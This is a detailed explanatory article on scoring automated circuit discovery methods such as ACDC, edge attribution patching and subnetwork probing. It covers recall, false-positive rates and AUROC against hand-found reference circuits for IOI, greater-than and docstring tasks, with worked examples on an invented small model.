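# Scoring circuit discovery methods by the edges they recover: ROC and precision-recall curves

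## Circuits, edges and the rates used to score them

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that carries out one task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. A language model does many things with one set of weights, and a part that does one thing is easier to understand than the whole. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand, through long series of experiments on one model and one behaviour. Circuit discovery methods automate the search. They take a model and a task and return a set of internal connections.

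One way to check the set of connections a method returns is to evaluate the method as a classifier. Researchers run it on a task whose circuit has already been worked out, then count how many of the known connections it recovers and how many others it includes. These counts change as the method becomes more or less strict, tracing a curve whose area summarizes the method's performance in one number. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) scored methods this way in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that removes connections one at a time.

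### A transformer drawn as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text as a vector. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Each layer usually has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one usually tested in this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

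Each component in a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so a diagram in which each layer feeds only the next leaves out direct connections between non-adjacent layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their account of the architecture on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe a residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every component reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. The stream does no processing, so a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 0 wrote unless a component in between deletes it. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which link the two layers directly however far apart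 they are.

The nodes of the graph are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that can receive its output, so even distant layers are connected. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and have no edges between them. All edges point forward, so the graph has no loops. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) state in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge into it. A circuit is a subgraph that links the input to the output.

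The rest of this section uses an invented model with few enough edges to count by hand. Its first layer has two heads, A and B, and an MLP, M. Its second layer has one head, C, and an MLP, N. The input has 6 outgoing edges, one to each of the five components and one to the output. A and B each have 4, to M, C, N and the output. M has 3, C has 2 and N has 1, for a total of 20. The same kind of graph for GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges.

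The same computation can be represented by different graphs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the version with links between distant layers "factorized" and distinguish it from a "treeified" version that separates every complete path from input to output. The two are mathematically equivalent, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Experiments on whole paths therefore quickly become impractical, and researchers usually compromise by working with edges. They can also choose how finely to divide the nodes, for example by splitting a head into its separate inputs or treating the same head at two token positions as two nodes.

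### Patching an edge

To learn whether an edge matters, researchers change the value it carries and observe how the model's output changes. This is called patching, and its most common form uses two prompts. The model performs the task on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has the same structure but lacks the detail that determines the answer. Researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output. They then run it on the clean prompt, replacing the value carried by the edge they are testing with the stored one.

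The effect of a patch depends on whether it is applied to a node or an edge. If the experimenter patches node A in the invented model, M, C, N and the output all receive A's corrupted value, so the effect on the answer combines everything A does. Patching the edge from A to C replaces only A's term in C's input, which is a sum of four terms, one each from the input, A, B and M. M, N and the output still receive A's clean value directly. The change can still affect N and the output, which come after C, but only through C.

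Testing a whole circuit means patching many edges at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov write the input to a node v during such a test as

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ], summed over all edges into v,

where i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, z is what the sending node produces in the current run, and z′ is what it produced on the corrupted prompt. With every i at 1 this is an ordinary clean run, and with every i at 0 it amounts to a corrupted one. One detail is easy to miss. In between, z need not equal the node's clean value, because the sending node may itself have received some corrupted input further up.

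Replacement values can come from a corrupted prompt, but some experiments use zeros or an average over many prompts instead. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results in practice. They suggested that this happens because zero is an arbitrary value, and later nodes may depend on the average output of earlier ones as if it were a constant. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another prompt but repeat their experiments with zeros, and the choice affects their scores considerably.

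### Three tasks with circuits found by hand

Three circuits that people had worked out became the standard answers for this kind of scoring. Conmy and colleagues used them, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the same three to test a faster method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over their sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Their corrupted prompts keep the sentence frame but fill it with three unrelated names, so that no single name is correct. They patched the direct path from each head to the output, then worked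 backwards from the heads that mattered. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The 26 include two heads that reduce the logit difference and eight backup heads, which have most of their effect only when the experimenter disables the main copying heads. Whether a backup head belongs in the circuit is partly a matter of definition, but a discovery method that leaves it out still scores lower.

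The greater-than task also uses GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should put its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. For the corrupted prompt, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes nearly every ending valid and so removes the reason to favor later ones. In the circuit they found, heads in the middle layers pick up the start year and pass it to the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, which raise the probability of later years.

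The docstring completion model is much smaller, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and was trained on English and Python. In one example, a function begins `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option)`. Its docstring, the description under the definition, has one line for `state`, one for `size`, and then a bare `:param`. The model should continue with `shape`, the argument that follows `size` in the definition. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, added the extra arguments to defeat easier rules, such as matching the third line to the third argument. On this harder version the model is right 56% of the time. Their circuit finds the previous argument in the definition and copies the name after it. They say that it recovers at most half of the model's performance and that they left several leads unexplored,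 which matters when the same circuit is used as the correct answer for scoring discovery methods.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Conmy and colleagues treat circuit discovery as binary classification of candidate edges, which are all the edges a method could keep or prune. An edge is positive if it belongs to the reference circuit, the circuit assumed to be correct for the test, and negative otherwise. The method classifies an edge as positive by keeping it and as negative by pruning it.

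Suppose the reference circuit in the invented model has five edges: input to A, input to C, A to C, C to N, and N to output. A discovery method returns six edges. It finds four of the five, missing input to C, and includes two edges from outside the reference circuit, input to N and C to output. The 20 candidate edges then fall into four groups.

| | In the reference circuit | Outside it | Total |
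|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4 true positives | 2 false positives | 6 |
| Pruned | 1 false negative | 13 true negatives | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Three rates follow from these counts.

- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of reference edges that the method keeps: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of edges outside the reference circuit that the method keeps: 2 / (2 + 13) ≈ 0.13.
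- Precision is the share of kept edges that belong to the reference circuit: 4 / (4 + 2) ≈ 0.67.

The same two false alarms look mild in the false-positive rate but fairly serious in precision, because the false-positive rate compares them with 15 edges and precision compares them with only six.

All three rates weight every edge equally. If the method had dropped the edge from N to the output instead of the one from input to C, recall would still be 0.80, even if most of the answer depended on the dropped edge. A false positive is only a disagreement with the reference, so if the edge from input to N matters but the original researchers overlooked it, including it still counts as an error. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits, which people made, probably include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

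Conmy and colleagues used the test to check whether a method finds the subgraph that corresponds to the algorithm the network runs, and whether it leaves out components that play no part in the behaviour. High recall is evidence of the first, and a low false-positive rate of the second. The test needs both rates, because a method that keeps all 20 edges of the invented model has perfect recall but a false-positive rate of 1, while one that keeps no edges has a false-positive rate of 0 but also a recall of 0. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two rates against each other, so a failure on either is visible. In the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe ACDC's results as relatively poor. Atkinson attributes its importance mostly to its framing of circuit discovery as something people can automate and grade against circuits they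 already know.

Faithfulness is the main alternative to scoring a circuit against a reference, and researchers can compute it for tasks that nobody has studied before. It measures how closely the model's behaviour is preserved when the experimenter patches everything outside the circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov normalise it as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the whole model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means full preservation, and 0 means the circuit does no better than a corrupted run. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, under which their IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Faithfulness can also miss omissions that a good reference would reveal. Wang and colleagues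 give the example of a model with two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which suffices. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, though it leaves out half of what the model uses. The scores also depend on the experimenter's choices, and Miller and colleagues found that they shift substantially with small changes in the patching method. Faithfulness and overlap with a reference can also disagree. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared two gradient-based discovery methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and a variant called EAP-IG. Both returned circuits whose nodes overlapped heavily with those of reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful.

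## Turning a published circuit into a list of correct edges

Scoring a method on a real model requires a list of candidate edges and a list of reference edges, as it did for the invented model in the last section. The papers on the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits mostly give diagrams, often with a single arrow for the links between two groups of heads. Conmy and colleagues converted these diagrams into lists of edges. They had to make several decisions that the diagrams left open, and every score computed from the lists depends on those decisions.

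### Counting the candidate edges

An attention head has three inputs. Its query and key determine which positions it attends to, and its value determines what it copies from them. Conmy and colleagues give each input its own incoming edges, so a method can keep the edge from head A to head C's query while pruning the edge from A to C's value.

Take a model with L layers, numbered from 0, each with H heads and one MLP. By the time the computation reaches layer l, the residual stream holds 1 + l(H + 1) outputs: the input itself, plus H heads and one MLP from each of the l layers before. Each of the 3H query, key and value inputs in layer l can read all of these. The MLP runs after the heads of its own layer, so it can read H more. The final output reads everything, which is 1 + L(H + 1) outputs. Adding these up gives

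candidate edges = (3H + 1) · S + LH + 1 + L(H + 1),

where S is the sum of 1 + l(H + 1) over all layers from l = 0 to L − 1.

For GPT-2 Small, L and H are both 12 and S is 870. The heads receive 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges, the MLPs receive 870 + 144 = 1,014, and the output receives 157, for a total of 32,491. About 96% of the candidate edges end at an attention head.

Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 edges for the same model, which is 432 more, or exactly three for each of the 144 heads. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues describe Conmy's graph as having four connected nodes per head: a query, a key, a value and an output. Counting the links from each head's query, key and value to its output as edges would account for the difference.

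The same reasoning reproduces the totals for smaller models. The docstring model has four layers of eight heads and no MLPs, so each input in layer l has edges from 1 + 8l outputs. That gives 1,248 edges into heads, 33 into the output and 96 inside the heads. The total is 1,377, which matches the number Conmy and colleagues report. For the model they studied with two layers of eight heads, the total is 305, which also matches.

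For large models, the total is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads. CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, has 40 layers of 40 heads, so the formula gives 3,877,661 candidate edges. Bhaskar and colleagues report 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 equals the number of edges that leave the input node: 4,800 to queries, keys and values, 40 to MLPs and one to the output. They seem to have left these edges out of their total, although the equation that defines their method includes a mask for them.

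A coarser graph has far fewer edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats each head as having a single input. Its graph of Pythia-160M, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads like GPT-2 Small, has 11,467 edges. Most of the reduction comes from merging each head's three inputs. The other 144 edges are absent because Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with the heads in their layer and don't receive those heads' outputs. Adding these edges back gives 11,611 for GPT-2 Small with one input per head. A false-positive rate of 1% would then mean roughly 100 wrong edges, compared with roughly 300 in the finer graph, so the rate means little unless the paper also states how its graph divides the heads.

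### From diagrams to edge lists

In the IOI diagram of Wang and colleagues, arrows run between classes of heads, and each arrow enters the receiving class either through the query or through the key and value. Conmy and colleagues turned each arrow into edges from every head in the sending class to every head in the receiving one. An arrow from a class of four heads to a class of three becomes 12 edges if it enters through the query, or 24 if it enters through the key and value. Wang and colleagues had evidence that the classes communicate, which is weaker than evidence that every pair of heads across them does.

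Conmy and colleagues also added all connections between the MLPs and these heads, the model's input and its output. The original study focused on attention heads, so it provided little evidence about which MLP edges matter. This step adds many edges. For example, a head in layer 9 has three inputs, each of which can receive edges from nine earlier MLPs, for a total of 27, and its output can go to three later MLPs. The final list for IOI has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the candidates.

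For Greater-than, Conmy and colleagues started from the circuit diagram of Hanna, Liu and Variengien. They included edges between MLPs in the same group, such as those of layers 8 to 11, but left out edges between heads in the same group. The published circuit also includes every connection from earlier layers to the queries of the middle-layer heads that pick up the start year. Conmy and colleagues calculated that these query edges would make up more than half of the circuit, so as a compromise they kept only the ones from early MLPs. The omitted query edges therefore count as negatives, even though they are in the published circuit. The final list has 262 edges, 0.8% of the candidates.

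The docstring list is the shortest, with 37 edges out of 1,377, or 2.7% (one passage of the paper has 39). Heimersheim and Janiak had tested a set of eight heads as a whole. They proposed which connections among the heads mattered most, but could not test the proposal because they had no software for editing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the proposed edges from the written description. They dropped two heads in the first layer that they considered irrelevant to docstring prompts. They also merged token positions, because treating each position separately would have slowed their experiments considerably. One head in the second layer does different jobs at two positions, so the merged graph combines both jobs in a single node.

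Bhaskar and colleagues do not use edge lists of this kind. They argue that people identified the important components of these circuits but not the edges between them, so they compare circuits with the manual ones only by their nodes, and for IOI they also ignore the MLPs. They overstate this a little, since the original diagrams do have arrows, but the arrows were tested much less than the heads.

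### Running the reference circuits alone

One way to check a reference circuit is to measure its faithfulness, as Conmy and colleagues did for all three. Besides using each task's own measure, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the whole model's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals 0 when they are identical.

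| Task | Reference edges | Task measure | Whole model | Reference alone | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | 262 | probability difference | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring | 37 | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

The IOI reference keeps 79% of the model's logit difference, and the greater-than reference keeps 86% of its probability difference. The docstring reference fails, on average scoring wrong completions above the right one. Keeping all 464 connections among the original eight heads improves the value only to −0.62, so most of the failure comes from something other than choosing the wrong 37 edges among those heads.

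This matters for scoring because a method can score lower for finding a circuit that performs better than the reference. In one run on the docstring task, ACDC returned a 98-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.32, fairly close to the whole model's. At most 37 of those edges can be in the reference, so precision cannot exceed 0.38, although the circuit does the task and the reference does not. ACDC also kept a head that was missing from the eight-head circuit and that Heimersheim and Janiak later added to improve their circuit's performance.

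Even the numbers in the table depend on how the experimenter isolates the circuit. Miller and colleagues reran published circuits under different patching schemes. Wang and colleagues had obtained their figure of 87% for IOI by patching the heads outside the circuit, which leaves intact every connection between two heads inside it, including connections missing from the diagram. When Miller and colleagues patched the edges outside the circuit instead, the average rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit separated the two names by a much wider margin than the whole model does. Results also varied widely between prompts, with few close to 100% and some above 10,000%.

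Smaller choices also shifted the IOI result. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their mean over many prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose with the number of prompts in that mean, and they reproduced the published 87% with only about four. Prompts that mention the two names in one order scored systematically higher than prompts with the other order. Wang and colleagues also divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average, and taking the ratio for each prompt before averaging gives a substantially different number.

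The docstring circuit was just as sensitive. Its score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues restricted each edge to the token positions specified in the original work. The score of the edge version rose sharply when they used mean activations instead of activations from another prompt. For a third circuit, which recalls the sport an athlete plays, switching from mean activations to activations from another prompt reduced accuracy to zero.

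Miller and colleagues conclude that the patching method is part of the definition of the task. If the experimenter replaces activations with zeros, the IOI circuit has to include whatever leads the model to predict a name. If the experimenter instead uses means taken over similar sentences, the information that a name should come next survives the patch, and the circuit only has to determine which name. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but they have different correct circuits, and an experimenter who has chosen one can usually say which patch suits it. When the reference circuit comes from one kind of patch and the discovery method uses another, the method loses points even if it finds the correct circuit for its own patch. Miller and colleagues found such a mismatch in Conmy's tests on tiny models compiled from known programs. Three methods had scored fairly weakly in those tests, but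 they recovered the circuits perfectly once the patches matched.

### Whether a task has one correct circuit

Even with the patching method fixed, a task may not have a single correct set of edges. Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. They ran it 12 times on each of several tasks in GPT-2 Small, changing only the random starting values. The 12 circuits for each task were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but their edges differed. In a typical pair, 50% to 70% of the edges in either circuit were in both.

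These overlaps give a rough idea of how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose one of the 12 circuits is the reference and another is scored against it. If the two are the same size and have overlap J, recall and precision both equal 2J / (1 + J), which is 0.67 for an overlap of 50% and 0.82 for 70%. A circuit about as faithful as the reference, found by the same method on the same data, would therefore miss about 18% to 33% of the "correct" edges.

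Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether such differences in edges reflect differences in computation. In their main task, copying, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and made three independent datasets for each. They ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

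The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts. Edges specific to one band helped on the others too, and a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Different edge lists therefore don't necessarily mean that the model handles rare and common words by separate mechanisms. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also had different edges, though they computed the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundant routes in the model. ACDC has to keep some routes and prune others, and small changes in the input can change which ones it keeps.

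A negative result like this could mean that the tests were not sensitive enough, so Bayat Makou and colleagues added a control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation in six of them that the models used different components for the two rules. Their procedure found both the structural and the functional difference. It could still miss an advantage on a circuit's own band if that advantage was below roughly 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, and it did not look at individual token positions.

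The copying task is not one of the three reference tasks, but there is related evidence for IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in three models, including GPT-2 Small, and found that the circuits fall into families by prompt template. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who enumerated every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error. The number of such circuits grew quickly with network size.

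Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This would make a reference more stable, but it could also remove real parts of the mechanism. If two routes work equally well and each run selects only one, a real route may appear in fewer than half of the runs.

### What label errors do to a score

A reference list can include spurious edges, which play no part in the task, and omit edges that do play a part. If these errors are random, we can calculate how each kind affects the score of a perfect method, one that ranks every edge of the true circuit above every other edge.

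The calculation uses the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside the reference. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Let v be the share of reference edges that are spurious. With probability 1 − v, the chosen reference edge is genuine, and the perfect method ranks it above the outside edge every time. With probability v it is spurious. The method then has no reason to prefer it to any other irrelevant edge and ranks it higher half the time. The AUROC is therefore

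(1 − v) · 1 + v · ½ = 1 − v/2.

Missing edges have a similar effect. If a share u of the edges outside the reference really belong to the circuit, the AUROC of a perfect method is 1 − u/2. Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, derived the general result for a different problem, in which algorithms predict unrecorded links between drugs and the diseases they treat. For a method whose AUROC against error-free labels would be A₀, the measured value is

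A = ½(u + v) + (1 − u − v) · A₀.

Put another way, label errors shrink the method's lead over guessing, A₀ − ½, by the factor 1 − u − v.

The two shares have very different denominators. Suppose the true IOI circuit has 1,300 edges and the reference lists only 1,041 of them. The 259 missing edges are spread among 31,882 edges outside the reference, so u is only 0.008 and a perfect method still has an AUROC of 0.996. Precision reacts far more strongly. A perfect method returns all 1,300 edges, of which 1,041 are in the reference, and its precision is 1,041 / 1,300 = 0.80. (Polanco and Newman state that precision shrinks by a factor of 1 − u, but that would give 0.99 here and does not match the direct count.)

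Suppose instead that the number of errors is the same, but 259 of the 1,041 listed edges are spurious and no true edges are missing. The spurious share is 0.249 and the AUROC drops to 0.876. The table gives precision and recall at the point where the perfect method returns exactly the true circuit.

| Errors in the IOI list | Edges in the true circuit | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
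| None | 1,041 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 259 edges missing | 1,300 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 259 edges spurious | 782 | 0.876 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A high AUROC is thus very little evidence that the reference is complete. It is somewhat better evidence that the reference contains few spurious edges. Polanco and Newman rearrange their formula to show that u + v can be at most 2(1 − A), so a measured AUROC of 0.95 would limit the spurious share to 10%. That bound holds only if the errors are random, and there are good reasons to think the errors in circuit lists are not.

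If edges are missing at random, they are as easy to find as the listed ones. Polanco and Newman point out that this may be false in their own data, because the easy links may already be on record. The same probably applies to circuits. People who search by hand notice large effects first, so the edges they overlook are likely to have small effects. A method that prunes weak edges would discard many of the 259, and its precision would fall less than the calculation suggests. The greater-than list is an exception, because its missing query edges were known and were left out to keep the list manageable.

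Spurious edges are also unlikely to be scattered at random, because joining whole groups of heads places them between heads that really are in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with methods including two that select components, and they counted every edge between the selected components as kept. If such a method finds the right heads, it also gets credit for the spurious edges between them, so its AUROC can exceed 1 − v/2. A method can also score higher if it makes the same omissions as the researchers who found the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues note that researchers working by hand tested one ablation at a time and did not consider interactions between ablations. ACDC also decides on one edge at a time, so it may overlook some of the same interactions, and the score does not penalize it for omitting edges that the reference also omits.

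The two negative heads in the IOI circuit reduce the logit difference, so a method that searches for edges that raise it is likely to discard them. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with that objective, it did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. With KL divergence as the objective, the heads appeared only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 edges, including edges between negative heads, but it also included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. If a method ranks a share s of the reference edges below every edge outside the reference, the AUROC of an otherwise perfect ranking falls to 1 − s. This is twice the loss that placing those edges at random would cause, because they rank below the non-reference edge in every comparison instead of half of them.

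## From a pruning threshold to a curve and an area

A single circuit has one recall and one false-positive rate, so it is one point on a plot. Every discovery method has a setting that controls how many edges it keeps, and researchers draw a curve by varying this setting and scoring each circuit they get, from very small to very large. Some methods only add edges as the setting loosens. Others may return a quite different circuit at each setting, in which case the area under their curve means something different.

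### Scoring every edge once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without carrying out the patch. Let L be a measure of success on the task, such as the logit difference. Let e_clean be the value an edge carries on the clean prompt and e_corr its value on the corrupted one. EAP assumes that L keeps changing at the rate it has at the clean value, which gives the first-order approximation

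L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean.

The right side is the dot product of two vectors. Syed and colleagues take its absolute value, average it over many pairs of prompts, and keep the k edges with the highest scores.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give the change in each node's output. The backward pass gives the gradient of L with respect to each node's input. That input is the sum of the values on its incoming edges, so a small change in any of those values has the same effect on L as an equal change in the sum. All edges into one input therefore share one gradient, and scoring an edge takes only a dot product between the sender's change and the receiver's gradient.

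Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components instead of edges. Michel, Levy and Neubig developed it in 2019 to shrink models by removing attention heads. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to corrupted prompts, so that the score of a component C is the average over prompts of

| (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x) |,

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and F the measure of success. This is the same approximation that EAP uses, applied to a component's whole output. They also normalise the scores within each layer. They score each head's query, key and value separately, along with each MLP, which makes 444 components in GPT-2 Small. The circuit consists of all edges between the k highest-scoring components.

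EAP and HISP both compute their scores before anyone chooses k. Raising k only adds edges, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Recall and the false-positive rate can therefore only rise or stay level, so the points form a rising curve. HISP's curve has much larger steps because each new component adds all its edges to the components already in the circuit. On GPT-2 Small, HISP has fewer than 450 possible circuits, compared with more than 32,000 for EAP.

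### Why EAP needs a task measure

Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence for ACDC, but EAP cannot use it. The divergence from the unpatched model is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching does not work in this case, since every edge would get a score of zero.

Suppose an experimenter moves an edge's value a fraction t of the way from clean to corrupted, and the KL divergence grows as 0.3t². ACDC makes the full patch, at t = 1, and would measure an increase of 0.3. EAP uses only the slope at t = 0, which is zero.

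Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own measure, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean input. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because it averages gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, and the gradient is generally zero only at the clean input. HISP should have the same problem as EAP, but Conmy and colleagues report areas for HISP with KL divergence and do not explain how they avoided a zero gradient.

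If EAP with logit difference beats ACDC with KL divergence, the cause could be either the method or the measure. Syed and colleagues therefore also ran ACDC with the task measures.

### Searching again for each setting

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, patching the edge while every edge it has already removed stays patched. It removes the edge for good if

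D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ.

Here G is the whole model, H is the current graph, H_new is H without the edge, D is the average KL divergence between the predictions of the two, and τ is the pruning threshold. (An appendix to the paper prints the general form of this rule with the two terms swapped. Anyone who implemented that version would remove edges because they matter.)

Each threshold needs its own run. A run takes at most about one forward pass per candidate edge, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, rather than exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. For GPT-2 Small, one point on the plot still takes up to about 33,000 passes.

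ACDC's circuits need not be nested, because each decision depends on the earlier ones. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one alone is nearly enough. Removing only edge 1 from the whole graph raises the KL divergence by 0.020, removing only edge 2 raises it by 0.005, and removing both raises it by 1.000. ACDC tests edge 1 first.

| Threshold τ | Test of edge 1 | Test of edge 2 | Circuit |
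|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | rise of 0.020, kept | rise of 0.005, removed | edge 1 |
| 0.05 | rise of 0.020, removed | rise of 0.980, kept | edge 2 |

The stricter threshold removes edge 1, which makes edge 2 indispensable, so neither circuit contains the other. The order of testing matters for the same reason. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and they found one case where a different order changed the results.

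Subnetwork probing (SP) also needs a new training run for each setting. It gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends the component's clean output with its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimize the KL divergence plus a penalty for keeping components, weighted by the setting λ. At the end, SP rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and every edge between two surviving components counts as kept. A larger λ usually gives a smaller circuit, but the smaller circuit need not lie inside the larger one. For induction, a task in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues trained with 32 values of λ from 0.01 to 250.

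However small the threshold τ is, ACDC removes any edge whose removal leaves the divergence unchanged or lowers it, so even a very low threshold does not keep the whole graph. If the reference includes such edges, ACDC may never reach a recall of 1, and the top right of its curve has to be drawn without data from its own runs.

### The area as a probability

When we calculated label errors in the last section, we treated the AUROC as the probability that a random reference edge ranks above a random non-reference edge. For a method that scores every edge, this follows from how the curve is drawn. Suppose there are P reference edges and N others, all with different scores, and we add them to the circuit one at a time from the top of the ranking. Each reference edge moves the point on the curve up by 1/P, and each non-reference edge moves it right by 1/N.

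Each move to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. Its width is 1/N. Its height is the recall at that moment, which is the share of reference edges that rank above the edge just added. Summing the N columns gives

AUROC = (pairs in which the reference edge ranks higher) / (P · N),

where a pair consists of one reference edge and one other edge. A pair drawn at random is in the right order with exactly this probability.

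The invented model with 20 edges, five of them in the reference, has 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs. Suppose EAP ranks the reference edges 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 11th. The top six edges then include four reference edges and two non-reference edges, the same counts as in the earlier example. The reference edges ranked 1st and 2nd have no non-reference edges above them, the one ranked 4th has one, the one ranked 6th has two, and the one ranked 11th has six. Nine of the 75 pairs are therefore in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 66/75 = 0.88.

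Only the order of the edges affects this number. If EAP overestimated every effect by a factor of two, the curve would be the same.

None of this works for separate runs of ACDC or SP, because those runs do not give edges scores. In the example with two interchangeable edges, suppose we consider only those two edges, and edge 1 is in the reference but edge 2 is not. The run at τ = 0.01 then has a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, while the run at τ = 0.05 has a recall of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1. No rising curve passes through both points. We also can't rank the two edges, since each run kept a different one.

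One solution is to use the runs to rank the edges. AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues, runs ACDC at 20 thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.09 by default. It scores each edge by the smallest threshold that removes it, and gives an infinite score to edges that no threshold removes. This restores the interpretation as a probability, but the circuits on the curve may not be ones that ACDC found. In the two-edge example, edge 2 gets a score of 0.01 and edge 1 a score of 0.05. The ranking produces a circuit with both edges, one with only edge 1, and an empty one, which cannot do the task and which ACDC never returned. It omits the circuit with only edge 2 that ACDC found.

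### The Pareto frontier and pessimistic steps

Conmy and colleagues sweep over values of τ for ACDC, λ for SP and k for HISP instead of building a ranking. They calculate recall and the false-positive rate for every circuit, then keep only the points on the Pareto frontier. A point is dropped if another has at least as much recall and no more false positives, and is strictly better on one of the two. The remaining points always rise from left to right. The published plots show the discarded ACDC and SP runs as separate dots, but these runs do not affect the area.

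To join the points, Conmy and colleagues draw "pessimistic" segments, which run horizontally from each point until they are below the next one and then go straight up. Between two circuits, the curve assumes that recall does not improve at all until the false-positive rate reaches that of the larger circuit. The two corners complete the curve: (0, 0) for keeping no edges and (1, 1) for keeping all of them. If x is the false-positive rate and y the recall, the area is

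Σ (1 − xᵢ)(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁),

summed over the points from left to right, ending with the corner (1, 1).

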